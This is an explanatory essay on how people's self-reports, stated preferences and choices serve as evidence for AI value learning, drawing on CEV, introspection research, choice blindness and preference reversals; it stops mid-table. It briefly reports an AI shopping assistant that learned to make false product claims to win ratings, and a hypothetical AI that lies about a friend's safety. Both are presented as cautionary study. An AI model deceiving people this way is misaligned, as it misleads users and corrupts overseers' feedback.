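# Human Self-Reports in Value Learning and the Case for a Tested Predictor of What People Want

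## What does value learning take from people, and what is a volition?

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence in which a system infers what people value from evidence about them, instead of having its designers write the values in by hand. It belongs to the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people would want. The most obvious evidence is what people say. Psychologists call a person's statement about their own preferences, reasons, feelings or intentions a self-report, and they have long disagreed about how far to trust self-reports. AI researchers face the same question. One proposal for avoiding part of it is to require a system to show that it can predict what living people want now before anyone trusts its account of what people would want if they were wiser or better informed.

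The case for learning values starts from the difficulty of writing them down. In 2001, Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then building a more intelligent system to bring about as much of it as possible. Soares discusses this suggestion in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. Soares points out that the best way to satisfy such a goal would be to manufacture enormous numbers of smiling puppets, a flaw Hibbard later accepted. For an alternative, Soares looks to how programmers get software to recognise cats in video. Writing a rule that identifies every cat is close to hopeless, so they train a system on labelled examples. A value learner would likewise learn from examples which outcomes people rate as good and which as bad.

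### What a system can learn from

Statements, such as instructions, survey answers and descriptions of one's priorities, are easy to collect. Economists call a preference "stated" when someone expresses it in words, ratings or hypothetical choices. The standard warning about taking statements literally is the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, uses the story to distinguish an agent that does what a person instructs from one that does what the person intends. He reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers against agents that follow instructions extremely literally.

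Much of chatbot training relies on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers train a preference model to predict which answer people will favour. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the preference model scores highly.

A revealed preference is one inferred from what someone actually chooses, without asking them. If a shopper keeps buying the cheaper coffee, an observer may infer that the shopper prefers it. But people care about many things they never get the chance to act on, as de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, so a system that learns from behaviour has to predict most of a person's values from a small sample. *Position* (2024), a paper on what AI alignment should aim at, lists among the objections to treating revealed preferences as the goal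 that people also prefer things that harm them.

A system can also wait and ask people how satisfied they are once they have lived with the result. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the wait matters by training a shopping assistant on satisfaction ratings, with a larger language model playing both the customer and the judge. They scored the customer's benefit as −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how close its price came to the cheapest suitable one. When the judge gave ratings straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training but benefit fell below zero. The assistant had learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution. When the judge saw a simulated outcome before giving a rating, satisfaction and benefit both rose. An online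 study with human participants also favoured the assistant trained on ratings given in hindsight.

Each of these inputs is evidence about something beyond itself. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference can serve as a proxy for a value but is a poor target in its own right. The idea of a volition is one attempt to name what these inputs are evidence about.

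### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduced the term "volition" with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. He guesses that it is in box A and asks a friend for that box, but the friend knows that the diamond is in box B.

Fred's request is what he says, "give me box A", and his decision is his choice to take box A. His volition is for box B, because it contains the thing he wants and he chose box A only because he was mistaken about the facts. A person's volition is what they would want if their mistakes were corrected. Fred's request and decision agree here, but they could differ. If he had chosen box B but said "A" by a slip of the tongue, his decision, but not his request, would have matched his volition.

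Yudkowsky gives four ways of saying what is wrong with simply handing over box A:

- Fred would be disappointed on opening it.
- He would predictably look back and wish he had chosen the other box.
- He wanted "the box containing the diamond", and he picked A only because he took it to be that box.
- If he had known which box held the diamond, he would have chosen B.

The four agree in the diamond case, but they do not always agree. Soares imagines an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The AI system abandons the friend somewhere dangerous, uses what this saves to improve the operator's life, and reports that the friend is safe. The operator believes the report and feels no disappointment or regret, but has not got what they wanted. Later satisfaction is good evidence of a volition only if the person finds out what really happened.

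Knowing Fred's volition does not settle how to help him, either. His friend could advise him to ask for B, open both boxes, hand him B, quietly move the diamond into A, or let him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. (Yudkowsky's list also includes destroying box A with a flamethrower.)

### Extrapolated volition and CEV

When we say that Fred wants box B, we are already imagining a slightly different Fred, one who knows where the diamond is. He is so similar to the real Fred that nobody notices the step. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they were improved in specified ways, such as knowing more or thinking for longer. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the idea, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because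 you expect that your friend would ask for it if they could see inside the refrigerator. The page names three directions in which to extrapolate a person: more knowledge of facts, more consideration of arguments, and greater self-knowledge, with some added self-control.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, place the idea among the philosophical theories of value called "ideal preference" or "full information" theories, which equate what is good for someone with what they would want under better conditions. They lead up to it by discussing desires about desires, as when Mary wants to eat cake but also wishes she didn't want it. Which desire should a helpful system serve?

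Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an extremely powerful AI should act on what humanity's extrapolated volitions agree on. He describes these volitions as what people would wish for if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to being who they would like to be, and had grown up further together. "Thought faster" covers someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would see a much simpler way after another week's thought. "Grown up further together" is included because people form their views in company, so a model of what they would come to want should not picture each of them deciding alone. The attraction of the scheme, as Tarleton (2010) describes it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, is that designers need not pick a moral theory and program it in, because the system's first job is to discover what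 goals people would want it to have on reflection.

On a page about the proposal at LessWrong, an online discussion forum, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" limits what the AI may do. It should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that cohere, and the word does not imply that everybody's wishes would fit together. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone, however one extrapolates them, would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, while people might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent the first and not interfere with the second. The strength and clarity of a preference matter as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%.

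All this requires a procedure that takes in knowledge about a person and outputs a construal of their volition. Yudkowsky calls the procedure a "dynamic" and acknowledges that the name doesn't guarantee that the procedure works. The name could also describe a process that models Fred as a potted plant and interprets the waving of his leaves. Partly for that reason, he added safeguards and tests to the proposal.

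### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky also offered three measures of how an extrapolation can go badly. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Spread is unpredictability in what the person would want. Whether someone will want a banana tomorrow might depend on things that nobody can know or compute today, so that the best forecast anyone can give is a 30% chance.

Muddle is self-contradiction. A muddled person does not want a banana if you give them one, but complains indignantly that they wanted one if you withhold it. Better information about tomorrow would not help, because the person would not accept any outcome.

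Distance is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated volition to the person as they are now, and it also reflects how firm the steps of the extrapolation were. Fred's actual decision is at distance zero. Choosing box B is a short distance away, because Fred would readily agree to it once somebody explained where the diamond was. At a medium distance, he would need extended education and argument before he agreed, though the answer would then look obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, he would find his own extrapolated volition incomprehensible, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from finding it outrageous or annoying. The greater the distance, the less Fred can check what others claim on his behalf. He can look inside the boxes, but he has no comparable way to confirm what he would want after decades of study.

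### Reliability and validity

Two terms from measurement theory help in judging any source of evidence about people. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree, and validity is how well a measurement captures what its user means to measure. Suppose a woman who weighs 70 kilos steps on a bathroom scale three times and it reads 75 each time. The scale has high reliability but poor validity as a measure of her weight. She cannot find the error by weighing herself again on the same scale. She needs a different scale, or an object of known weight to put on this one.

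Validity also depends on the purpose. The same scale works for finding out how much weight she has lost since March, because the extra five kilos cancel out. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people's stated priorities relate to the AI answers they reward, similarly recommends judging a preference report by its intended use. That use might be explaining how someone perceives an answer, estimating how much weight they give to a feature such as length, or predicting their next choice.

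Fred's answers behave much like the scale. If asked ten times which box he wants, he will say "A" ten times, so his reports are perfectly reliable, but as evidence of his volition they are wrong every time. Watching what he does is no better, because he would also reach for A. The choice of criterion, the observation against which researchers score a prediction, therefore matters a great deal. In the experiment behind *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an AI agent that had seen people's earlier choices matched their preferences better, on average, than an agent working from their written statements. The criterion was a further set of the same people's choices. A model that predicts "Fred will take box A" would be right by that standard, but wrong if the criterion were the box he would pick after seeing inside both.

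### Why early writers on machine ethics doubted self-report

Early writers on machine ethics worried that people often don't know what they want. In *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) argued that a machine far more capable than humans would need values that fully reflect those of humanity, because people could no longer count on supervising it or bargaining with it. They added that "our lack of introspective access to the causes of our moral intuitions" complicates the task, citing work by Joshua Greene and Jonathan Haidt on moral judgement. Three years later, Muehlhauser and Helm wrote that people don't seem to know their own desires and values. They cited experiments in which people explained choices they had never made. They also quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1984 that "our goals themselves are ambiguous" and that it is a mistake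 to think we have well-defined wishes that only need to be expressed more clearly.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Shulman and colleagues, Muehlhauser and Helm, and Soares (who raises the same worry about the operators of an AI system) all wrote for MIRI, and they took their evidence from psychologists rather than gathering their own. Shulman and colleagues give the matter only one sentence, and its claim is narrower than a general distrust of self-report. A person may not know what causes their moral intuitions and still know what those intuitions are, such as that a particular act seems cruel. Ignorance of causes mainly undermines the reasons and principles that people offer for their verdicts. Those reasons would be especially useful to a value learner, since it must extend people's judgements to situations that nobody has yet judged.

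Yudkowsky has a separate argument against stated principles, and it would hold even if introspection worked well. He directs it at people who propose to give an AI a short moral code, his stock example being Ten Commandments. Suppose, he says, that a function U(x) represents how much people value a state of the world x, and that it is a sum of many parts, one for each drive in human psychology:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

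The designers give the machine rough copies of ten of the parts, V₁ to V₁₀. Some error arises because V₁ does not quite match U₁, but more is lost because the machine ignores U₁₁ to U₂₄₅ altogether. Such an AI might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty because liberty was not on the list. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who explains that a system that optimises over many variables, with a goal that depends on only some of them, will often push the others to extreme values.

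The figure of 245 is an illustration, and Yudkowsky concedes that human psychology does not run on utility functions. Part of his case is also dated. He argued that a moral principle makes sense only to a listener who already shares human emotions and can fill in what the words leave out, but a language model trained on vast amounts of human writing can fill in a good deal of that. Soares answers that working out what people meant does not by itself lead a system to act on it. The ability to interpret people's words also helps less with values they never listed. Someone who spends an afternoon answering a survey about their values is unlikely to produce a more complete list than the philosopher William Frankena, whose inventory of things worth having for their own sake begins with life, consciousness and activity and has more than 25 entries. Arbital considers even that inventory certainly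 incomplete.

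## Do people know why they choose what they choose?

People can usually give a reason for taking a job, ending a friendship or buying one pair of stockings rather than another. If a shopper says she chose her stockings for their sheerness, a value learner can look for sheer ones next time, but this only works if sheerness influenced her choice.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often don't know why they choose what they choose. They held that people are aware of the results of their thinking but may have "little or no direct introspective access" to the processes that produce those results. For example, people can recall their mother's maiden name at once but have no idea how they did it. They explain their choices much more readily, and Nisbett and Wilson proposed that they do so by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, using theories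 shared within their culture.

### What people said had moved them

In one study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to judge the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, and most seemed to find the question strange.

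In another study, 81 male students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then took a word-association test that included naming a detergent. Learning the pairs raised the average frequency of the target words, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, their mothers used it, or they liked the box.

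People also got cause and effect backwards. Students watched one of two versions of an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students who saw the cold version denied that disliking him had affected these ratings, and claimed that the three traits had made them dislike him.

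People also make the opposite mistake of crediting something that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who read it said it had added to the impact.

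Nisbett and Wilson also drew on older work, including a 1931 experiment by Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked past, and they typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third ever mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Before giving this hint, Maier had shown some people another that he knew was useless, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and denied that the moving cord had.

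Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also concede that many of the explanations may have been partly right. Memorising "ocean" and "moon" made students more likely to name Tide, but a student whose mother used Tide could be correct that this mattered too. Some of the people who denied that position had swayed them may just not have wanted to look silly.

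The studies cast doubt on one kind of self-report in particular, people's later explanations of which features caused their choices. The shoppers did know which stockings they had picked. It is a separate question whether a preference that depends on the order of items in a row tells us much about what someone values.

### Could a stranger have given the same explanation?

If people explain themselves with shared theories, an outsider who holds the same theories should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in an experiment that he and Wilson describe. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five factors: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether she had an excellent academic record, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident,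 and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, then said how each factor had influenced each rating.

Other people, the observers, never saw a file. They answered questions such as how much knowing that someone was quite attractive would affect their liking for her. The table gives correlations, where 1 means two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

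| Rating | Readers' explanations compared with observers' guesses | Readers' explanations compared with the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers were very accurate about what affected their ratings of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson argue that this is because everybody knows what is supposed to count as a sign of intelligence. Both groups did badly at explaining ratings of liking, for which the culture has no such clear rules. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of self-knowledge. An accurate report should count as evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who has a general description of the situation.

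Nisbett and Wilson applied the same reasoning to experts. In studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, the weights participants said they gave each piece of information were at least somewhat related to the weights researchers inferred from their judgements. But these professionals had learned formal rules for weighing evidence, and may only have been reciting them. Nisbett and Wilson suggest asking a stockbroker what weights the broker at the next desk uses. If that answer predicts his own decisions as well as his report about himself does, the self-report adds nothing.

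Suppose a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. Most people would guess that reason without asking him. Nisbett and Wilson joke that the only private knowledge he adds is a quick check that his six worst enemies weren't there. A value-learning system that already knows why people in general enjoy parties learns very little about this man from his explanation, even if it is true.

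The correlations are weaker evidence for the claim about observers than they appear, because each compares average answers about only five facts. Each woman also read only one version of the file, so nobody could establish what had influenced any particular reader, and the averages would hide a few readers with real insight. Critics disputed the statistics, and a reanalysis of the same data found signs that readers did have some access to their own reasoning. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenter expected. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, for example, an experimenter apologised to students for the noise of a power saw during a film and then asked whether it had affected their ratings. The noise had not affected the ratings,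 but 55% said it had lowered at least one of them, and some may have been agreeing with the apology.

The 1981 critique also calls the comparison with observers confounded. We would expect the two groups to agree if neither had any insight, but also if the readers found ordinary reasons by looking inward and the observers guessed those reasons correctly. This objection is strong for judgments of intelligence, where both groups were right, but weaker for judgments of liking, where both were wrong in much the same way.

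The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended a different kind of verbal report, in which people say what they are thinking while they work on a task. They thought researchers could learn a great deal from these reports if they combined them with other data. Saying "now I'm comparing the prices" is easier than explaining afterwards why one bought the cheaper coffee, because the person only has to voice a thought they are having. Nisbett and Wilson's studies don't rule this out. They questioned people seconds or minutes after the event, and they say they did not test what people could report if interrupted in the middle of a decision or coached to pay attention. Reports of current thoughts would still miss any influence that people never think about, which apparently includes the position of the stockings.

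### Explaining a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group's explanations were wrong on average, but they could rarely show that a particular person had given a false reason. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) remarked that Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but that no programme of experiments had continued its work. They used a card trick to continue it themselves.

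Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. For each pair, the experimenter held up two cards and the participant pointed to one. The experimenter then laid both cards face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On some trials, the participant picked it up and explained the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each visible one, so the participant ended up holding the face they had just turned down.

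Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, not counting two people the researchers excluded because the experimenter had fumbled the trick. Afterwards the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, told the participants about the trick, and let anyone who now claimed to have noticed something pick out the suspicious photographs. Including the swaps identified this way, participants detected at most 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. They noticed more when they had unlimited time to choose, but even then, with dissimilar faces, they caught no more than 27% of swaps at the time. Johansson and colleagues named the effect "choice blindness".

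Some people explained their choice with reasons that could only apply to the wrong photograph. For example, a man who had chosen a blonde woman might say he picked her for her dark hair. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false account without meaning to deceive. Other people described the face they had originally chosen, such as by praising a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they now held was not smiling. Many remarks, such as that she had a nice face, would have fitted either photograph.

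Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap scored them all for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones. On what Johansson and colleagues call a radical reading, this makes ordinary explanations suspect too, since people might be making those up in the same way. But an invented explanation can sound just like a true one, so the similarity does not show how many ordinary explanations are false. It does show that a listener, human or machine, cannot rely on confidence or detail to pick out the true ones.

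People also overestimate their ability to notice a swap. When the researchers described the trick as a hypothetical experiment to participants who had not noticed any swap, 84% thought they would have spotted it.

The effect also occurs with tastes and smells, as well as faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010), shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and then sampled their choice again while explaining it. The experimenters had secretly switched the contents of the containers. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta et al., 2014) reports that researchers have replicated choice blindness in a variety of domains.

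People can also fail to notice when their answers to moral and political questions are reversed. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested this with a paper survey on general moral principles and issues then in the news. After participants filled in the form, a magic trick reversed two of their answers. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of their two. Many gave coherent and unequivocal arguments for the position they had just rejected.

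The survey result may cast doubt on people's stated opinions as well as their explanations of why they chose them. Someone who argues for the opposite of their original answer may not have held that view very firmly, in which case both the answer and the argument are poor guides to what they believe. Or they may hold the view but be able to argue for either side when a questioner seems to expect it, in which case only the argument is a poor guide.

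### Did people really fail to notice?

All these detection rates depend on people reporting the swap. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many participants notice it and keep quiet. They showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs on a computer and asked them to choose the picture in each pair that they thought had been rated more beautiful. On eight of 30 trials, the computer then displayed the picture they had rejected, and participants looked at it for five seconds before explaining why they had chosen it.

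Participants objected to 56% of the swaps. At the end, the researchers revealed the manipulation, showed everyone all the pairs and asked which ones the computer had swapped. Participants identified 84% of the swapped pairs and, on average, wrongly picked fewer than one unswapped pair each. Ten people had not objected to any swaps during the experiment, but they still identified between six and seven of the eight on average. Nine of these ten had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of them said they had gone along with it and given reasons for the picture in front of them.

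A second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of women's faces, gave a less clear result. Participants objected to 60% of the swaps, but could later identify only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. In both experiments, pupils widened more after swaps, including those nobody had mentioned, than after ordinary trials.

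The evidence of silent detection from Grassi and colleagues is strong for the colour photographs but weaker for faces, though they call it conclusive. The evidence for faces relies more on pupil widening, which does not show that the person knew what was wrong. In the second experiment, pupils widened even after swaps that people neither reported nor picked out later. Grassi and colleagues attribute the low score for faces partly to poor memory for strangers, since a person may notice a swap and then forget which face it involved. That is plausible, but it makes it hard to tell whether someone noticed and forgot or never noticed.

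They also grant that their results may not fully apply to experiments with card tricks. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest, a psychology news service, that interviews after the 2005 experiment confirmed that participants were not simply afraid to say something odd was going on. Grassi and colleagues counter that complaining to someone who has just handed you a card comes close to accusing them of cheating. A card trick is also very convincing. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people would reject a face they wanted with great confidence if they had reached it through a wrong movement. People may therefore judge whether they got what they chose partly by whether they made the right movement. In the card trick, they make the right movement by pointing to the correct card, and only the face is wrong.

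For a value learner, it matters a good deal whether people are just as blind to swaps when they care about the choice. Grassi and colleagues cite studies where children caught about 85% of swaps between familiar chocolate brands and adults caught nearly all changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. Other studies found that people with strong attitudes detected more changes. The evidence is mixed, as the title *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* shows. Still, choosing between two strangers' faces with nothing at stake is probably close to the worst case for noticing a swap.

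If Grassi and colleagues are right, choice blindness is much less alarming as evidence about what people want, because many of the participants knew all along what they had chosen. But this doesn't make people's explanations any more trustworthy. Eight people knowingly gave reasons for choosing a picture they had rejected, because they thought the task required it. An interviewer who asks people to justify their choices, or a company that asks raters why they preferred one chatbot answer to another, could collect the same kind of reasons.

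### From reasons to wants

Muehlhauser and Helm's 2012 survey brought this psychology into the literature on AI alignment, and the photograph experiment is the first evidence they present. They get some details wrong, such as describing the participants as men, although 70 of the 120 were women. They also give "I like her smile", said by someone who had originally chosen a solemn face, as an example of confabulation. In Johansson and colleagues' example, the person is holding the photograph of the solemn face and says that he chose her because she smiled, which Johansson and colleagues count as a truthful memory of the original choice.

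The survey's next case comes from research on split-brain patients, whose hemispheres can no longer communicate normally. Researchers showed the word "walk" to one patient's right hemisphere, and he got up and left. When they asked him why, he answered with his left hemisphere, which had not seen the word, and said he wanted a drink from the fridge. The story illustrates confabulation, but this man's speaking hemisphere had no access to the real reason, so we can't infer from his case how often people with intact brains confabulate.

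Muehlhauser and Helm write that the smell of fresh bread, a trace of foul-smelling spray too faint to notice consciously, and a feeling of cleanliness significantly affect people's moral judgements. They cite only one paper for each effect, which is weak support for such surprising claims. Even if all three effects are real, a person can report a moral judgement without knowing what caused it.

Muehlhauser and Helm draw a much broader conclusion from cognitive science. They argue that people infer what they themselves want the same way they infer what others want, and often get it wrong. They hoped neuroscience might offer a way around this problem by extracting a person's values directly from the brain system responsible for deliberate, goal-directed choice.

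Nisbett and Wilson distinguished the processes of thought from its contents, and they granted that people know more than any observer about their own sensations, emotions, evaluations and plans. Someone can misjudge why he enjoyed a party and still know that he enjoyed it. The experiments on stockings, word pairs and job applicants are all about processes. On that evidence, a value learner should trust a stated preference ("I'd rather have this one") more than the reason given for it ("because it's sheerer"). To find out which features matter to someone, it should vary the features and see how the person's choices change.

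Some of the older experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed do cast doubt on reports of feelings. In one, people who feared snakes looked at slides of snakes while listening to a recording they believed was their own heartbeat. It never sped up for the snakes. Afterwards these participants went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who knew the sounds were not their heartbeats, but they reported being just as frightened of snakes. Nisbett and Wilson took this to mean that the participants' fear had fallen without their being able to report it. The reports may also have been correct, and the participants may have approached the snake for some other reason.

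The evidence against people's memories of their own opinions is stronger. In 1973, Goethals and Reckman published a study in which high-school students gave their views on 30 social issues, including busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, small groups of students who agreed about busing discussed it with another student, who was secretly working for the researchers and argued persistently for the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing came to oppose it. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original answer, warning that they had kept the first questionnaires and would check. On average, students who had originally favoured busing remembered having opposed it. None of them said that the discussion had changed their mind. A system would have learned these students' earlier views more accurately from the old questionnaires than by asking them.

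## Do people have settled preferences to report?

If people know what they prefer better than they know why, a value learner can use their stated preferences and ignore their explanations. This assumes that people have preferences before anyone asks. A bathroom scale can be wrong about a woman's weight because she has a weight for it to measure. If someone's preference changes with how a researcher asks about it, they may have no settled preference for their answer to match.

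Some of the clearest evidence comes from gambling. Suppose a safe bet offers a 90% chance of winning $10, and a long shot offers a 30% chance of winning $30. Each pays $9 on average. Many people would rather play the safe bet. But if a researcher asks the same people for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they may say $8 for the safe bet and $12 for the long shot. These prices imply that they value the long shot more, even though they chose the safe bet. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

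Fred asked for the wrong box because he didn't know where the diamond was. People who choose one bet but put a higher price on the other know the odds and prizes exactly, so no missing fact would settle whether their choice or their prices show what they want.

### Two answers about the same bets

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic predicted this pattern before they found it. They had noticed that people pay most attention to the chances of winning when choosing between bets, but to the amounts of money when pricing them. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) describes experiments with pairs of bets designed to exploit this difference. One pair consisted of a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 33% chance of winning $16, with small losses otherwise. The average payoffs were within a cent of each other.

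In the first experiment, 173 male students chose a bet from each pair and, about an hour later, named a minimum selling price for each bet. They chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they then put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they later put a higher price on the safe bet only 6% of the time. The students rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), so they were not indifferent between the bets. Their ratings were just as high for the choices that their prices later contradicted.

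These bets were imaginary, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran another experiment in which 14 students played for money on a roulette wheel. They asked about each pair three times and reminded the students of their earlier answers before the third time. After a student named a price for a bet, the experimenter drew a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the student sold the bet for the amount of the offer, and otherwise the student played it. This rule gave students a reason to price honestly, because anyone who exaggerated risked missing a sale they would have welcomed. Even so, six of the 14 reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five more sometimes did.

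Could the students simply have been making slips? Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this with some algebra. Suppose that a person truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, however one asks, but gives the wrong answer with probability r when choosing and s when pricing. To choose the safe bet and then price the long shot higher, they must slip exactly once, which has the probability

p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

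The other three combinations of answers have similar formulas. Let a be the share of cases where students favoured the safe bet both times, d the share where they favoured the long shot both times, b the share where they chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher, and c the share with the opposite inconsistency. Combining the four formulas gives

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c)

In the first experiment, a was 0.085, b was 0.425, c was 0.031 and d was 0.459, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, reached when p is one half, so true preferences combined with random slips of this kind could not have produced the students' answers. The other experiments also gave values above 0.25.

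Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting down, but too little when the chance of winning is poor. Choosing between two bets gives them no such starting point. One student said that he had looked at the odds when choosing, but that when pricing he had looked only at the points he could win. The wording of the pricing question also matters. In the first experiment, students who named selling prices overpriced the long shots by $3.56 on average. In another experiment, students named the most they would pay to play, and the overpricing disappeared. They still put a higher price on the long shot in about half of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet.

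In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1973), Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with patrons of a Las Vegas casino and found reversals there too. Slovic's review of this research, *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reports that for a typical pair of bets, 87% of the patrons who chose the safe bet set a higher selling price on the long shot.

People also reverse their preferences when no gambling is involved. Slovic describes a study he ran with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which participants considered a payment of $1,600 in a year and a half and one of $2,500 in five years. When asked to choose, 74% took the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one. He and other colleagues also found that reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners instead of money. That fits the explanation,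 since a dinner doesn't come with a dollar figure to start from.

### Economists try to make the effect disappear

Preference reversals were a problem for economists, whose theories assume that people rank options consistently and choose the one they rank highest. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott wrote that their experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) were "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They started from 13 criticisms and possible flaws. They gave participants stronger incentives, let them say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the questions, and checked whether people were naming high prices out of a habit of bargaining. Economists ran the sessions in case people behaved oddly around psychologists. Reversals remained common despite these precautions.

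Other economists raised the payoffs, put the money on a desk in front of the participants, or let people trade the bets, but according to Slovic none of this eliminated reversals. Two teams did eliminate them, in markets where people repeated the task, saw the results, and faced harsh penalties for inconsistency. One of these studies was Cox and Grether (1996), *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*. Collins and James (2015) describe its result more cautiously, saying that reversals became less frequent.

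Inconsistent preferences can lose people money because a trader can exploit them with a "money pump". Someone might value the safe bet at $8 and the long shot at $12, but would rather play the safe bet. The trader sells her the long shot for $12, lets her swap it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for $8. She has lost $4 without playing either bet, and the trader can start again.

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students who had reversed while playing for real money. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing about this money pump. The other two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected their true feelings about the bets. Most of the students seem to have regarded the inconsistency as a mistake once they saw it. However, the interviewer pressed them harder the longer they resisted, so some may have just given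 in.

### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

How much people will pay for a product can also depend on an unrelated number. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed six products to 55 business students and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. Each student had a chance of having to buy one of the products. The table compares the average prices stated by the fifth of students with the lowest numbers and the fifth with the highest.

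| Product | Lowest numbers | Highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
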